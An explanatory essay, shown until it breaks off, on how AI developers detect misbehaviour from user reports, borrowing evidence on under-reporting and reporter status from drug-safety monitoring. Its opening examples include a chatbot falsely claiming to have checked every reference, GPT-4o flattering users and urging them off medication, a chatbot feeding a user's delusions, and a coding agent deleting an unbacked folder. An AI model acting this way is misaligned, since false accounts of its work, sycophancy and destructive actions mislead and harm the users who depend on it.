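# User reports of AI misbehaviour: how reporters' status and language affect what developers detect

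## How a user report becomes evidence of a fault

A user report of AI misbehaviour is an account of something an AI model did wrong, given by someone who used the model or was affected by it. Misbehaviour means conduct that the developer did not intend and that leaves someone worse off. For example, a chatbot may tell a student that it has checked every reference in an essay when it has opened none of them, or agree night after night with a man who believes that a hidden power has chosen him for a mission. A coding agent asked to tidy a project may delete a folder that had no backup. Developers test models before release, but some faults appear only in real use, and developers learn of many of these when users complain to customer support, press a feedback button or post online.

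The developer sees reports of such harms, but reports measure them poorly. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how often the harm happens for a given amount of use, how much use there is, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. They were writing about public incident databases, but a count of the reports a company receives has the same defect. The company usually knows how much people use its model, but not how likely each group of users is to report a fault. If engineers in Seattle report one fault in ten and shopkeepers in Dhaka report one in two hundred, a developer who only counts reports will conclude that the engineers are the ones with the problem.

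Two episodes from the spring of 2025 show how differently developers can respond to user reports. In late April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained on Twitter that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, threads on Reddit described severe mental health crises in people whom ChatGPT had apparently drawn into "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found no comparably decisive public action on those reports. The obvious reason is that a company can reverse an update more easily than it can fix a pattern of interaction that develops slowly. Dai and colleagues also suggest, as speculation, that likes and retweets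 aggregated the complaints on Twitter, while those on Reddit remained individual stories. Two cases are too few to show which reason mattered more.

### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from drug-safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance. A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected harm that someone sends unprompted. A signal is information suggesting a possible new causal link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* describes a signal as "essentially only a hypothesis", typically based on more than one report. An older definition, which Caduff-Janosa (2013) taught in *Principles of Signal Detection*, limited the term to links that were unknown or incompletely documented. The newer definition also covers new information about a known effect, such as evidence that one group is at higher risk. Under the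 newer definition, if a developer already knows that its model sometimes invents drug doses in English, evidence that it does so far more often in Hausa is still a signal.

Reporter status is the standing a recipient gives a reporter based on, for example, their profession, online following, customer tier or fluency in English. It depends on the recipient, so a pharmacist may have high status with a drug regulator but very low status with a software company's support team.

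### From harm to investigation

Before anyone investigates a harm, it has to pass through recognition, report, receipt, triage, grouping and statistical detection.

Recognition means that somebody notices something wrong and connects it with the model. Spontaneous reporting depends on this. *Pharmacovigilance*, an overview of drug monitoring centred on Oman, describes such reporting as the work of people who connect a drug with a suspected event. The student with the unchecked references may learn of the problem only when a teacher does, or never. The man with the mission is very unlikely to complain. Dai and colleagues therefore include users' loved ones among potential reporters.

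To report a harm, a person must recognise it, think it worth mentioning, find the reporting channel and describe it, perhaps in a second language. People can fail even at the first step. Dai and colleagues cite a study whose participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harm, partly because they did not know how others had fared.

The report also has to reach the model's developer. The programmer may complain to the firm that sells the coding tool, but that firm may have built the tool on another company's model and may not pass the complaint on. A post in a Bengali Facebook group reaches the developer only if someone at the company looks there.

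Triage, the first sorting, determines which reports staff read, in what order, and who reads them. Status and language can directly affect triage, since a hurried reader may judge a report by its sender and its prose. Staff then group reports of the same fault. Drug regulators have a shared dictionary for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, codes each adverse event with a term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that AI has no equivalent standardised system for classifying incidents. The next step is statistical detection, in which staff check whether a group of reports is larger than expected. If it is, investigators try to reproduce the behaviour, read the logs where they exist and look for a cause.

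### A worked example

The share of harms that reaches a reviewer is the product of the shares that survive each step. If a group suffers *N* harms, its members recognise a share *r* of them, they report a share *p* of the harms they recognise, and triage keeps a share *k* of those reports, then the number that reaches a reviewer is

*N* × *r* × *p* × *k*.

The formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each share is calculated only from what passed the previous step. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity every report arrives and concerns a single harm.

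| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harms that users recognise | 60%, or 600 | 50%, or 500 |
| Share of those that users report | 10%, or 60 | 3%, or 15 |
| Share of those that triage keeps | 80%, or 48 | 30%, or 4 to 5 |

Both groups suffered equally, but the reviewer sees about 10.7 reports from group A for each one from group B. This gap is the product of smaller gaps at three steps: a factor of 1.2 at recognition, 3.3 at reporting and 2.7 at triage.

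Repairing only one step therefore has a limited effect. If the developer raised group B's triage share to 80%, 12 reports would get through. If it instead raised group B's reporting share to 10%, 15 would. Both changes together would bring the number to 40. The remaining gap would come from recognition, which a better form or a fairer queue would not change.

Small numbers of reports also delay detection. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, accepted a statistical signal in drug data only if at least five reports supported it. If a developer applied the same minimum to each group separately, an average of about 104 harms would occur in group A before the fault qualified, and about 1,111 in group B. If staff filed group B's few reports under two or three different faults, detection would take even longer.

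The reviewer would see the same 48 reports and the same 4 or 5 if group B had suffered only 94 harms and had passed every step at group A's rates. The reviewer therefore can't tell from the counts whether a group suffered few harms or reported few of them. To find out, the developer needs outside information about either how many harms occurred or the rates at which each group passes the steps.

### Drug-safety monitoring

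Medicine has worked with incomplete reports for six decades, since the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and spread to more than 50 countries. By 1959 German doctors were seeing cases of phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs. The drug harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, of whom 40% died, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. In 1961 an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, raised the alarm in a letter to *The Lancet*, reporting malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, against a usual 1.5%. After that, as *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts, spontaneous reporting became systematic and regulated.

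McBride was a doctor writing in a leading medical journal, and some later reporting systems were slow to accept reports from people who weren't doctors. Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 as a voluntary early-warning system for suspected drug reactions, but patients could not report to it directly until 2005. In 2014 they still sent only about 7% of some 25,000 reports a year, according to *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, published by the MHRA, the British medicines regulator. By November 2025 the scheme had collected more than 1.3 million reports, and the public had become its largest contributor. The MHRA tells people they don't need to be certain of the cause before they report.

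The American database for drugs is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. In March 2026 the FDA began to replace FAERS and six other databases with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System. Together the old databases took in about 6 million reports a year. Researchers still use the name FAERS. VigiBase, the global database, belongs to a World Health Organization programme that started in 1968 with ten member countries, according to *WHODrug*. More than 160 countries now send reports to VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. At the end of 2025 VigiBase held 42.4 million reports and FAERS held 26.3 million. About 11 million reports were in both.

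The mix of reporters varies widely between these systems. Leaving out COVID-19 vaccines, and counting only reports that identify the type of reporter, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers sent 53.4% of reports in FAERS and 41.2% in VigiBase. In Japan's national database, consumers sent 7.4% and physicians 70.5%, probably because the Japanese system relies on health professionals. Intake, the channels and steps by which an organisation receives, sorts and stores reports, thus seems to shape who appears in the data. Reports are also unevenly spread across regions. The WHO's African Region accounts for 1.6% of VigiBase reports and the Americas for 43.7%. Those shares alone don't show whether the African Region's low figure reflects fewer medicines taken, fewer harms recognised or fewer reports sent. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre advises in its *VigiBase Custom Searches* that the data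 are suited to generating hypotheses, not testing them.

### Why AI policy writers took it as a model

Pre-release tests of an AI model, like clinical trials, cover far fewer people and situations than real use does. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, cite the FDA's monitoring as a precedent, because the agency can add a warning label to a drug or remove it as observations from practice accumulate. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, give a political reason for collecting reports. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and reports narrow that gap without anyone having to agree in advance on which risks are real.

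*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a working group at the request of the state's governor, makes the fullest official case for adverse event reporting. Such a system collects reports of harmful events, which are mandatory for some people and companies and voluntary for others. Its designers have to decide which events count, what a report contains, who files it and who receives it. The working group expects the system to reveal harms that no regulator had listed beforehand, prompt repairs before costly accidents, and help government and industry coordinate. They also expect it to cost comparatively little, because companies spend money on reporting only when something goes wrong.

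Some of this is hard to reconcile with the difficulties they list. Someone has to read the reports, and they cite an estimate that puts the cost of one American scheme for handling cyber incidents in the billions of dollars over ten years. They also advise starting with a narrow set of reportable harms to limit noise, but a narrow list makes it harder to discover harms nobody expected. To address this, they suggest reviewing the list often and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. That is sensible, but it leaves much of the discovery of unexpected harms to voluntary reporting, where differences between groups of reporters can have the most effect.

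Bommasani and colleagues discuss under-reporting mainly as a matter of compliance and incentives. Dai and colleagues ask whether some groups report at different rates, and they use COVID-19 vaccination as an example. Early in the campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and discussed it as a general side effect. Later analysis found the raised risk in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed the affected group sooner if they had split the reports by age and sex from the start.

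California has since put part of the idea into law. SB 53, in CounselStack's copy of the text, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give developers and the public a way to report a "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office will publish a report on what it receives from 2027. The cases of the student, the man with the mission and the programmer would almost certainly fall outside the definition. The developer's own intake remains the main route for reporting ordinary misbehaviour.

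### Where AI differs from drugs

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so reports from different years can accumulate. But developers change models often. The GPT-4o update, for example, lasted little more than a week. In the worked example, a version that short-lived could be replaced before group B produced five reports, and the fault could carry over to a successor with a different name.

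One fault can also take many forms. General-purpose models are used in so many settings that their harms vary widely in kind and in whom they affect (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025). GPT-4o's flattery led it to give one user bad medical advice and to agree with another that the earth is flat. A reviewer who groups reports by subject would file those two separately. Any count of incidents also depends on whether a recurring failure is treated as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

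The last difference favours AI developers. Drug monitors often lack good figures on how many people take a medicine, whereas a company that hosts its own model has logs showing how much the model is used and sometimes the conversation behind a complaint. Privacy limits what the company can do with these logs, and nobody holds central logs for a model that people download and run on their own machines. Logs also don't record effects outside the service. They may show that the agent deleted a folder, but not that the folder held the only copy of someone's work. Even for failures inside the service, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

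## Why most harms go unreported, and whose are missing

### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count of the same harms that does not depend on reports. In medicine, they closely monitor a set of patients, count the drug reactions they find, and check how many reached the official reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 such studies from 12 countries, which used a wide variety of methods. In the median study, 94% of the reactions never reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%.

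The invented figures in the worked example are not extreme. Group A's users reported 60 of their 1,000 harms, so 94% went unreported, which is exactly the median. Group B's users reported 15 of 1,000, so 98.5% went unreported, slightly above the upper end of the middle range.

For comparing groups, the spread is more troubling than the median. If 94% of harms went unreported in every group, the counts would be far too low but still in the right proportion. But if one group left 82% of harms unreported and another left 98%, the first would file 18 reports for every 100 harms and the second would file two. Their report counts would differ ninefold even if they had suffered equally.

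The 94% also includes reactions that doctors never connected with the drug as well as reactions that they connected with it but didn't report. It therefore doesn't show whether recognition or reporting needs to improve.

In general practice, more serious drug reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported. In the five studies that allowed the comparison, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it remained 95% even for serious reactions. In nineteen studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. Overall, Hazell and Shakir found no significant difference between general practice and hospitals.

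Toxic epidermal necrolysis is one of the most severe drug reactions. Large areas of skin die and peel away, and patients often need treatment in a burn unit. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) examined Canadian cases from 1995 to 2000. The national monitoring programme had received 25 reports, six of them of fatal cases. Hospital discharge records held 4,349 admissions under a diagnostic code that also covers other conditions, and the researchers estimated that 674 of these were toxic epidermal necrolysis. On that estimate, doctors and hospitals had reported 4% of cases. The estimate of 674 is open to dispute, but the 14 burn centres that supplied figures had alone admitted 250 such patients, ten times the number of reports the national programme received.

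Some hospitals report a much larger share of harms. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cite an Australian centre where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. In another study, of several Australian hospitals, staff reported 43.7% of 222 cases of anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction) after antimicrobial drugs. Even for grave harms, the share that goes unreported depends heavily on where they happen.

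### Why professionals do not report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman proposed a set of reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Recent reviews use expanded lists of well over seven reasons. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used one such list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries. The table gives the main reasons, with the share of studies that found each one and the average share of respondents who gave it.

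| Reason | Meaning | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report, or how and where | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Putting it off, or lacking time or interest | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | Believing it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
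| No form | Having no reporting form when it is needed | 34% | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fear of becoming involved in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back about earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

The two columns of figures rank the reasons differently. The share of studies partly reflects what the survey writers thought to ask. Only six studies recorded lack of feedback, but in those six an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason, about the same as for complacency. Lack of a reporting form also ranks low by share of studies, although respondents gave it as a reason nearly as often as ignorance. A manager who went by the number of studies could put too much into training and too little into making forms available.

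Health professionals seem willing to report harms from drugs. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that on average 84% considered reporting part of their duty, but 34% did not know how to do it. In nine of the Ethiopian surveys, between 58.5% and 93.6% of respondents also thought they had to be sure the drug was responsible before they reported, which defeats the purpose of a system meant to collect suspicions. In many other countries, professionals do not know whom to tell. *An Awareness of Pharmacovigilance Among Healthcare Professionals* (Putri, Ikawati and colleagues, 2023) found that, across 25 surveys, between 25% and 73% were unaware of their national drug-safety centre. In two of those surveys, staff wrote reactions into the patient's chart but never sent a report, mainly because they had no form.

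Doctors also leave out harms they think are already well known. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 76% of physicians gave this as a reason for not reporting, ahead of the reaction being trivial (71%) or its cause being uncertain (66%). Leaving out familiar reactions does little to hinder the discovery of new kinds of harm, but it withholds evidence that a known harm affects one group more often, which can also be a signal.

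All of this evidence is self-reported. None of the 65 studies described the professionals who did not respond, and people who skip a questionnaire about reporting may well be the ones who don't report.

### Why patients do not report

Researchers have studied patients much less. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies that met their criteria. Ignorance was again the most common reason for not reporting. It appeared in ten of the studies, and between 11% and 73% of respondents gave it. However, the category is too broad to act on because it covers both people who did not recognise the reaction and people who recognised it but did not know they could report it.

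Complacency, the belief that only safe drugs are on sale, is closely related to failure to recognise a harm, because someone who believes this has less reason to suspect a drug. It appeared in six studies and among 15% to 36% of respondents.

Other patients know that the medicine harmed them but don't know where to report it. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, another systematic review, found that most patients were unaware of reporting systems and that others were confused about how to report. Some patients in Costa and colleagues' studies thought that reporting was the doctor's job. Others had told a doctor who played the reaction down, and took it no further. Reporter status therefore matters before any report exists, because the patient first has to convince a professional.

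Some patients see no point in reporting because they heard nothing after an earlier report or because the reaction has passed. Only 4% to 17% of respondents said that reporting took too much time or work, or that they forgot or put it off. These figures may understate the difficulty of the process, because people who have never heard of the form can't complain about it. Fear was not a separate category among patients' reasons for not reporting, although Inman lists it among doctors' reasons. Patients who do report mostly want to spare others the same experience.

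### Whose harms are missing

The best-documented differences in reporting are between countries. From 2000 to 2009, high-income countries each sent VigiBase, the global database, between 3 and 613 reports a year per million inhabitants, while low-income countries each sent between 0 and 21. The highest rate among rich countries was about 29 times the highest among poor ones. But at least one rich country sent only 3 reports per million, so wealth alone does not ensure a high reporting rate.

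*Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, a master's thesis (Dhakal, 2025), extended the comparison to 2022 and examined education and life expectancy as well as income. Each of the three, adjusted for inequality within the country, accounted for 40% to 44% of the variation in reporting rates. Because they rise and fall together, Dhakal tested them one at a time, so the results do not show which matters most.

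Fewer drug reactions in poorer countries are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large. A review that Dhakal cites found that drug reactions contributed to a median of 5.5% of hospital admissions in developing countries and 6.3% in developed ones. The comparison is imperfect because these are shares of admissions, and people in poorer countries may enter hospital less often and take fewer medicines.

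Consumers sent 47% of reports from the most developed countries and 14% from the least developed, where physicians sent nearly half. So in the least developed countries, a harm usually enters the database only if the patient reached a professional who noticed and reported it.

In Ghana, reporting of adverse drug reactions rose from a low rate, though some reports were lost along the way. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) cites figures from the national regulator's newsletter showing an increase from 13 reports per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018, against a customary target of 200. The study's own results put the national rate for 2018 at 64, so the rate grew either nearly tenfold or about fivefold.

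In one municipality, Ho, health workers recorded 1,227 suspected reactions over five years, and 1,192 of them never reached the national centre. Of those missing reports, 1,188 had arrived at the municipal health office, which didn't forward them, so ignorance and lethargy among those who saw the harm can't explain the loss. The unforwarded reports came from public health programmes, including school deworming, iron and folate tablets for girls, and the mass distribution of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The missing harms were therefore concentrated among people treated in those programmes, many of them children. If the office had forwarded the reports, Ho would have met the target in every year of the study.

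Larger-scale evidence from vaccine monitoring also indicates that low reporting in poor countries is not a fixed trait of their people. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* tracked how many countries met a World Health Organization indicator for reporting serious events after vaccination. In the African Region, the number rose from three in 2020 to 28 in 2021, then fell to 22 in 2022. Those 22 were 47% of the region's countries, compared with 32% in the Americas. The rise coincided with the introduction of COVID-19 vaccines, and the later drop suggests that keeping the gains takes continued effort.

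The evidence within countries is thin. In Costa and colleagues' review, all three studies that found a link with education found that people with more schooling were more likely to report. Older people were more likely to report in two studies, and younger people in one. One study each linked higher income, higher social grade and living in an urban area to a greater readiness to report. Some of these studies measured the intention to report, which is a weak guide to behaviour. Two of them found men readier to report than women, for example, yet Panajotovikj and Mestres found that 60% of VigiBase reports concern female patients. Both findings could be true if women receive more prescriptions or suffer more reactions.

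There is almost no evidence on how language and ethnicity affect reporting. None of the 13 patient studies yielded a significant link with either, but the review listed only significant links, so it is unclear how many of the studies tested for one. Panajotovikj and Mestres compared four large databases by region, type of reporter, age, sex and weight, but not by language, ethnicity or education. Even basic details are often missing. The American database FAERS records the patient's sex in 54% of reports and age in 60%. Where a database does not record a trait, nobody can calculate how many reports came from each group, let alone what share of its harms the group reported. A gap between, for example, Spanish and English speakers in the same city could be as wide as the gap between countries and not show up in the data.

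### What has raised reporting

Paudyal, Al-hamid and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 28 studies of attempts to increase reporting. Seven were randomised trials, all of which tested education. They pooled five of these trials and estimated that education multiplied reports by 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1). Reports of serious reactions rose about fourfold and reports of unexpected ones about fivefold, so the extra reports were not mainly trivial.

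That effect is large, but the starting rate is very low. If professionals report 6% of harms, a 3.5-fold increase raises that to 21%, which still leaves almost four in five harms unreported.

The average also hides how much the effect depends on the method. Workshops for physicians in Portugal raised reporting fourfold on average over the following 20 months. In the same trial, telephone interviews made no significant difference, and any effect soon faded. A one-hour visit to Portuguese pharmacists raised reporting nearly sixfold over four months, with all of the increase among community pharmacists, not hospital pharmacists. A Spanish group session of under half an hour, with printed material, raised reporting by 65% over four months. In Sweden, emails to the heads of primary care units had no significant effect on reporting. One-page letters sent three times to doctors and nurses had no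 significant effect either, although they did bring in more high-quality reports.

Paudyal and colleagues left the two Swedish trials out of the pooled estimate, partly because neither involved personal contact. The 3.5-fold figure therefore applies to active teaching, and little can be inferred from it about reminders. The trials also had serious weaknesses; for example, people in the control groups may have picked up the lesson from colleagues. García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that the effect of teaching declines over time and recommend repeating the teaching periodically.

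Rewards also appear to increase reporting. Reports rose by 379% in a Saudi study that offered extra leave and an employee-of-the-month award, and by 855% in a Chinese study that combined rewards with penalties. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. The evidence for making the form easier to access is weaker, but doing so can be cheap. One regional drug-safety centre in northern Portugal estimated that each report it gained through hyperlinks cost about €16, compared with €20 for each report gained through its first round of teaching.

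Only one of the 28 studies tried to reach the general public, through a campaign in Scottish pharmacies, so there is very little evidence on how to get more reports from patients, and even less on how to get them from the patients who report least. A campaign that raises the total number of reports can also make the imbalance worse. If group A in the worked example tripled its reports from 60 to 180 while group B stayed at 15, the ratio between the groups would rise from 4:1 to 12:1.

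### Which causes would affect users of an AI model

The evidence above comes from patients and health professionals, so applying it to AI users is an inference. Some causes of underreporting should carry over almost unchanged. The belief that a harm is already well known probably discourages AI users from reporting even more than it discourages doctors, since most people have heard that chatbots make things up. A Hausa speaker who receives an invented drug dose may dismiss it as a familiar problem and not report it.

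Diffidence and insecurity probably also discourage reporting. Just as a doctor may be unsure whether the drug or the disease caused a rash, a user may be unsure whether the model failed or the question was badly worded. Someone writing in a second language has more reason to suspect the question, and may rephrase it and try again without reporting anything. The link between education and reporting would probably appear among AI users too, at least where a report requires a written description.

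Not knowing where to report harm should be a smaller obstacle when the product has a feedback button on the screen. It remains a large obstacle for people harmed by someone else's use of the model, and for customers of a firm that built its product on another company's model. Like the municipal office in Ho, such a firm may hold a thousand complaints that the developer has never seen.

Fear could deter AI users from reporting more than it deters patients. A useful report of AI misbehaviour often includes the conversation, which may reveal an illness or show that an employee used the model against company rules. The man who believed in his mission would have to hand over months of private conversations. But some of Inman's reasons for not reporting, such as a doctor's guilt at having prescribed the drug, have no obvious counterpart for an ordinary user.

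The remedies for underreporting carry over to AI less easily than the causes do. A developer can't hold workshops for hundreds of millions of people, and the easiest substitute, messaging every user, resembles the Swedish emails and letters that failed to raise reporting. A prompt inside the product just after something has gone wrong might work better, because users wouldn't have to look for a form. But it would reach only people who are still using the product and can read the language of the prompt.

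## What patients' reports add to doctors' reports

Drug regulators long assumed that only health professionals should describe drug reactions. When regulators began taking reports directly from patients, researchers could test whether lower-status reporters add signals or mostly noise.

### How patients gained the right to report

The United States has accepted patients' reports since the 1960s. Most European countries began much later, with the Netherlands and Denmark starting around 2003, Britain in 2005 and Norway in 2010. Sienkiewicz, Burzyńska and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, date the start of patient reporting across the European Union to July 2012.

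Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which already took reports of drug reactions from doctors, began accepting them from pharmacists in 1997 and from nurses, midwives and health visitors in 2002. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011) recount in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* that an official working party considered adding patients in 1983, after the arthritis drug benoxaprofen was withdrawn. It decided against this and advised patients to tell their doctors, hoping the doctors would report the reactions. Since professionals typically leave more than nine in ten reactions unreported, most of what patients told their doctors was probably never passed on.

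The main fear about patients' reports was that people without medical training would blame the wrong drug, misname the reaction or send in trivial complaints. Some countries accepted these reports but did not treat them the same as professionals'. In Norway, regional centres assessed whether a drug had caused the reaction only when a health professional had sent the report, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions in Norway* (Vaismoradi, Logan and colleagues, 2019).

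### The Yellow Card evaluation

Avery and colleagues compared every report that patients and professionals sent to the Yellow Card scheme between October 2005 and September 2007.

| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Suspected reactions per report (median) | 3 | 2 |
| Words describing the reaction (median) | 45 | 15 |
| Reports naming more than one suspected drug | 16.1% | 9% |
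| Reports with a reaction the regulator classes as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Reaction led to hospital admission | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Reaction was life-threatening | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| Reaction was fatal | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Delay before reporting (median) | 104 days | 28 days |

Patients' reports were about as likely as professionals' to include a reaction on the regulator's list of serious reactions. Professionals reported more deaths and hospital admissions, as one would expect, since patients who die cannot report. Avery and colleagues recommend asking both groups the same questions about seriousness, so differences between the forms may account for part of the gap.

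The delay is harder to interpret, because more than 60% of patients' reports lacked the dates needed to calculate it. Some patients were also reporting old reactions at the first opportunity; the longest delay was 14,994 days, or 41 years. This backlog can't fully explain the delay, because among patients who had not recovered, the median was still 147 days in the second year, down from 195 in the first.

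The extra detail in patients' reports was often useful. In a sample of 230 patients' reports and 179 professionals' reports, 47% of patients described the effect on their lives, compared with 12% of professionals. In addition, 26% of patients said that the reaction improved when they stopped the drug, and 7% said that it came back when they started again, which are details that assessors need to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. Reviewers who assessed a selection of cases rated most of the links between drug and reaction as "possible", whether a patient or a professional had sent the report.

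Avery and colleagues counted combinations of a drug and a reaction to see whether the patients' reports changed what the regulator could detect. They found 41,001, and only 10.6% appeared in both groups' reports. They then looked for statistical signals, meaning combinations that had at least three reports and a reaction more than twice as common in reports on that drug as in reports on other drugs.

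Professionals' reports produced 1,939 signals, or 6.7% of their combinations, and patients' reports produced 649, or 3.9%. Part of this difference is probably because the patients' dataset was smaller, so a combination was less likely to reach three reports. Professionals' signals were also more likely to concern serious reactions (48% against 28.5%) and drugs under intensive monitoring, mostly new ones (30.7% against 10.9%). But patients' signals were as likely as professionals' to be new, since about 15% of a random sample from each group were absent from the drug's official product information.

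Combining patients' reports with professionals' reports produced 508 additional signals and removed 186 that the professionals' reports had produced alone. Among serious reactions missing from the product information, it added 47 signals and removed eight. The evaluation's summary describes the 508 as signals that neither set produced alone. Avery's slides, *Evaluation of patient reporting to the Yellow Card System*, describe them only as signals that the professionals' reports had not produced, in which case some may already have been visible in the patients' reports. On either reading, combining the reports added almost three times as many signals as it removed.

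Adding patients' reports to doctors' reports can help detect a link between a drug and a reaction by raising the number of reports, for example from two to three. But it can also hide a link if patients send many reports about the drug's other effects, or often report the same reaction with other drugs, because the combination of that drug and reaction then no longer stands out.

A statistical signal does not prove harm, however. Almost any large batch of extra reports will push some combinations over the threshold, a few of them by chance. A better test would be to count how many of the 508 led to a new warning. Avery and colleagues did not do this, but they put a long-term study of regulatory action at the top of their list of future research.

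### What each group notices

Studies in other countries also found that patients and professionals report different harms. In Denmark, patients' reports were more likely than other reports to concern psychiatric reactions (odds ratio 1.70) and the reproductive system and breasts (2.02). They were much less likely to concern the blood and lymphatic system (0.22) or the liver and bile ducts (0.14). A plausible reason is that patients can notice anxiety or a loss of interest in sex themselves, but usually need a laboratory test to discover a falling blood count. Danish patients also reported nine reactions that nobody else had reported, including a stroke caused by a blood clot.

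In the first three years of patient reporting in the Netherlands, the national drug-safety centre, Lareb, received 2,522 reports from patients and 10,635 from professionals. The two groups named similar drugs and reactions. Patients called 5.2% of reactions life-threatening, compared with 2.7% for professionals, which reverses the British pattern. How serious patients' reports look may therefore depend as much on the reporting form and on who hears about the scheme as on patients' judgement.

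Reviews that pool such studies broadly agree with the British evaluation. Sienkiewicz and colleagues summarise a review by Inácio and colleagues, which concluded that patients' main contribution was new information, including how severe a reaction was and how it affected daily life. Another review they summarise found that between 11% and 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from professionals' voluntary reports. Rolfes and colleagues in the Netherlands also found that a reaction's effect on daily life mattered to patients when they reported it.

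Publicity affects patients' reporting more than professionals'. After a Dutch television programme about statins, which lower cholesterol, patients' reports on these drugs rose for a time while professionals' reports continued as usual. Yet Berrewaerts, Delbecque and colleagues write in *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* (2016) that patients' reports were about as serious as those from professionals. In Australia, media coverage prompted 43% of the 3,415 calls to a telephone line for patients over two years, but callers still reported 105 serious reactions and hospital admissions that professionals had not reported. Publicity can therefore distort the number of reports, but the individual reports can still be useful.

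The reports also show signs of noise. Sienkiewicz, Burzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect and Direct 65+ Patient Reporting*, studied reports on anti-inflammatory drugs in people over 65. For drug combinations, they used only reports that named at least five drugs. As expected, professionals more often reported internal bleeding and acute kidney injury, while patients more often reported headache and pain. But patients also more often reported chronic kidney disease, which usually takes a blood test to detect.

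The other drugs on those patients' forms suggest an explanation. Six drugs that suppress stomach acid appeared in patients' reports on the painkiller naproxen 28 to 48 percentage points more often than in professionals' reports. These differences add up to 227 points, so the patients' reports must have listed more than two of the six drugs each on average. People rarely take several of these drugs together, since they all do the same job. One source may have produced many similar reports, perhaps lawyers preparing a lawsuit over kidney damage. If so, the problem was duplication and coordination, which an analyst can look for directly, rather than patients' poor judgement.

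### Paroxetine

The antidepressant paroxetine went on sale in Britain in 1991 as Seroxat. Patients who tried to stop taking it described dizziness and sensations like electric shocks in the head, and some described suicidal thoughts that began when their dose changed. The manufacturer told patients in its leaflet that the tablets were not addictive, and the regulator regarded withdrawal reactions as generally mild.

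In October 2002 the BBC broadcast a documentary about the drug, and more than a thousand viewers sent emails. Charles Medawar, a consumer campaigner, and Andrew Herxheimer, a clinical pharmacologist, analysed these emails and later compared users' accounts with doctors' Yellow Cards. They found that users described feelings and behaviour much more fully than doctors did. Doctors had reported withdrawal problems too, but Medawar and Herxheimer argued that the regulator had miscoded and misanalysed some of those reports.

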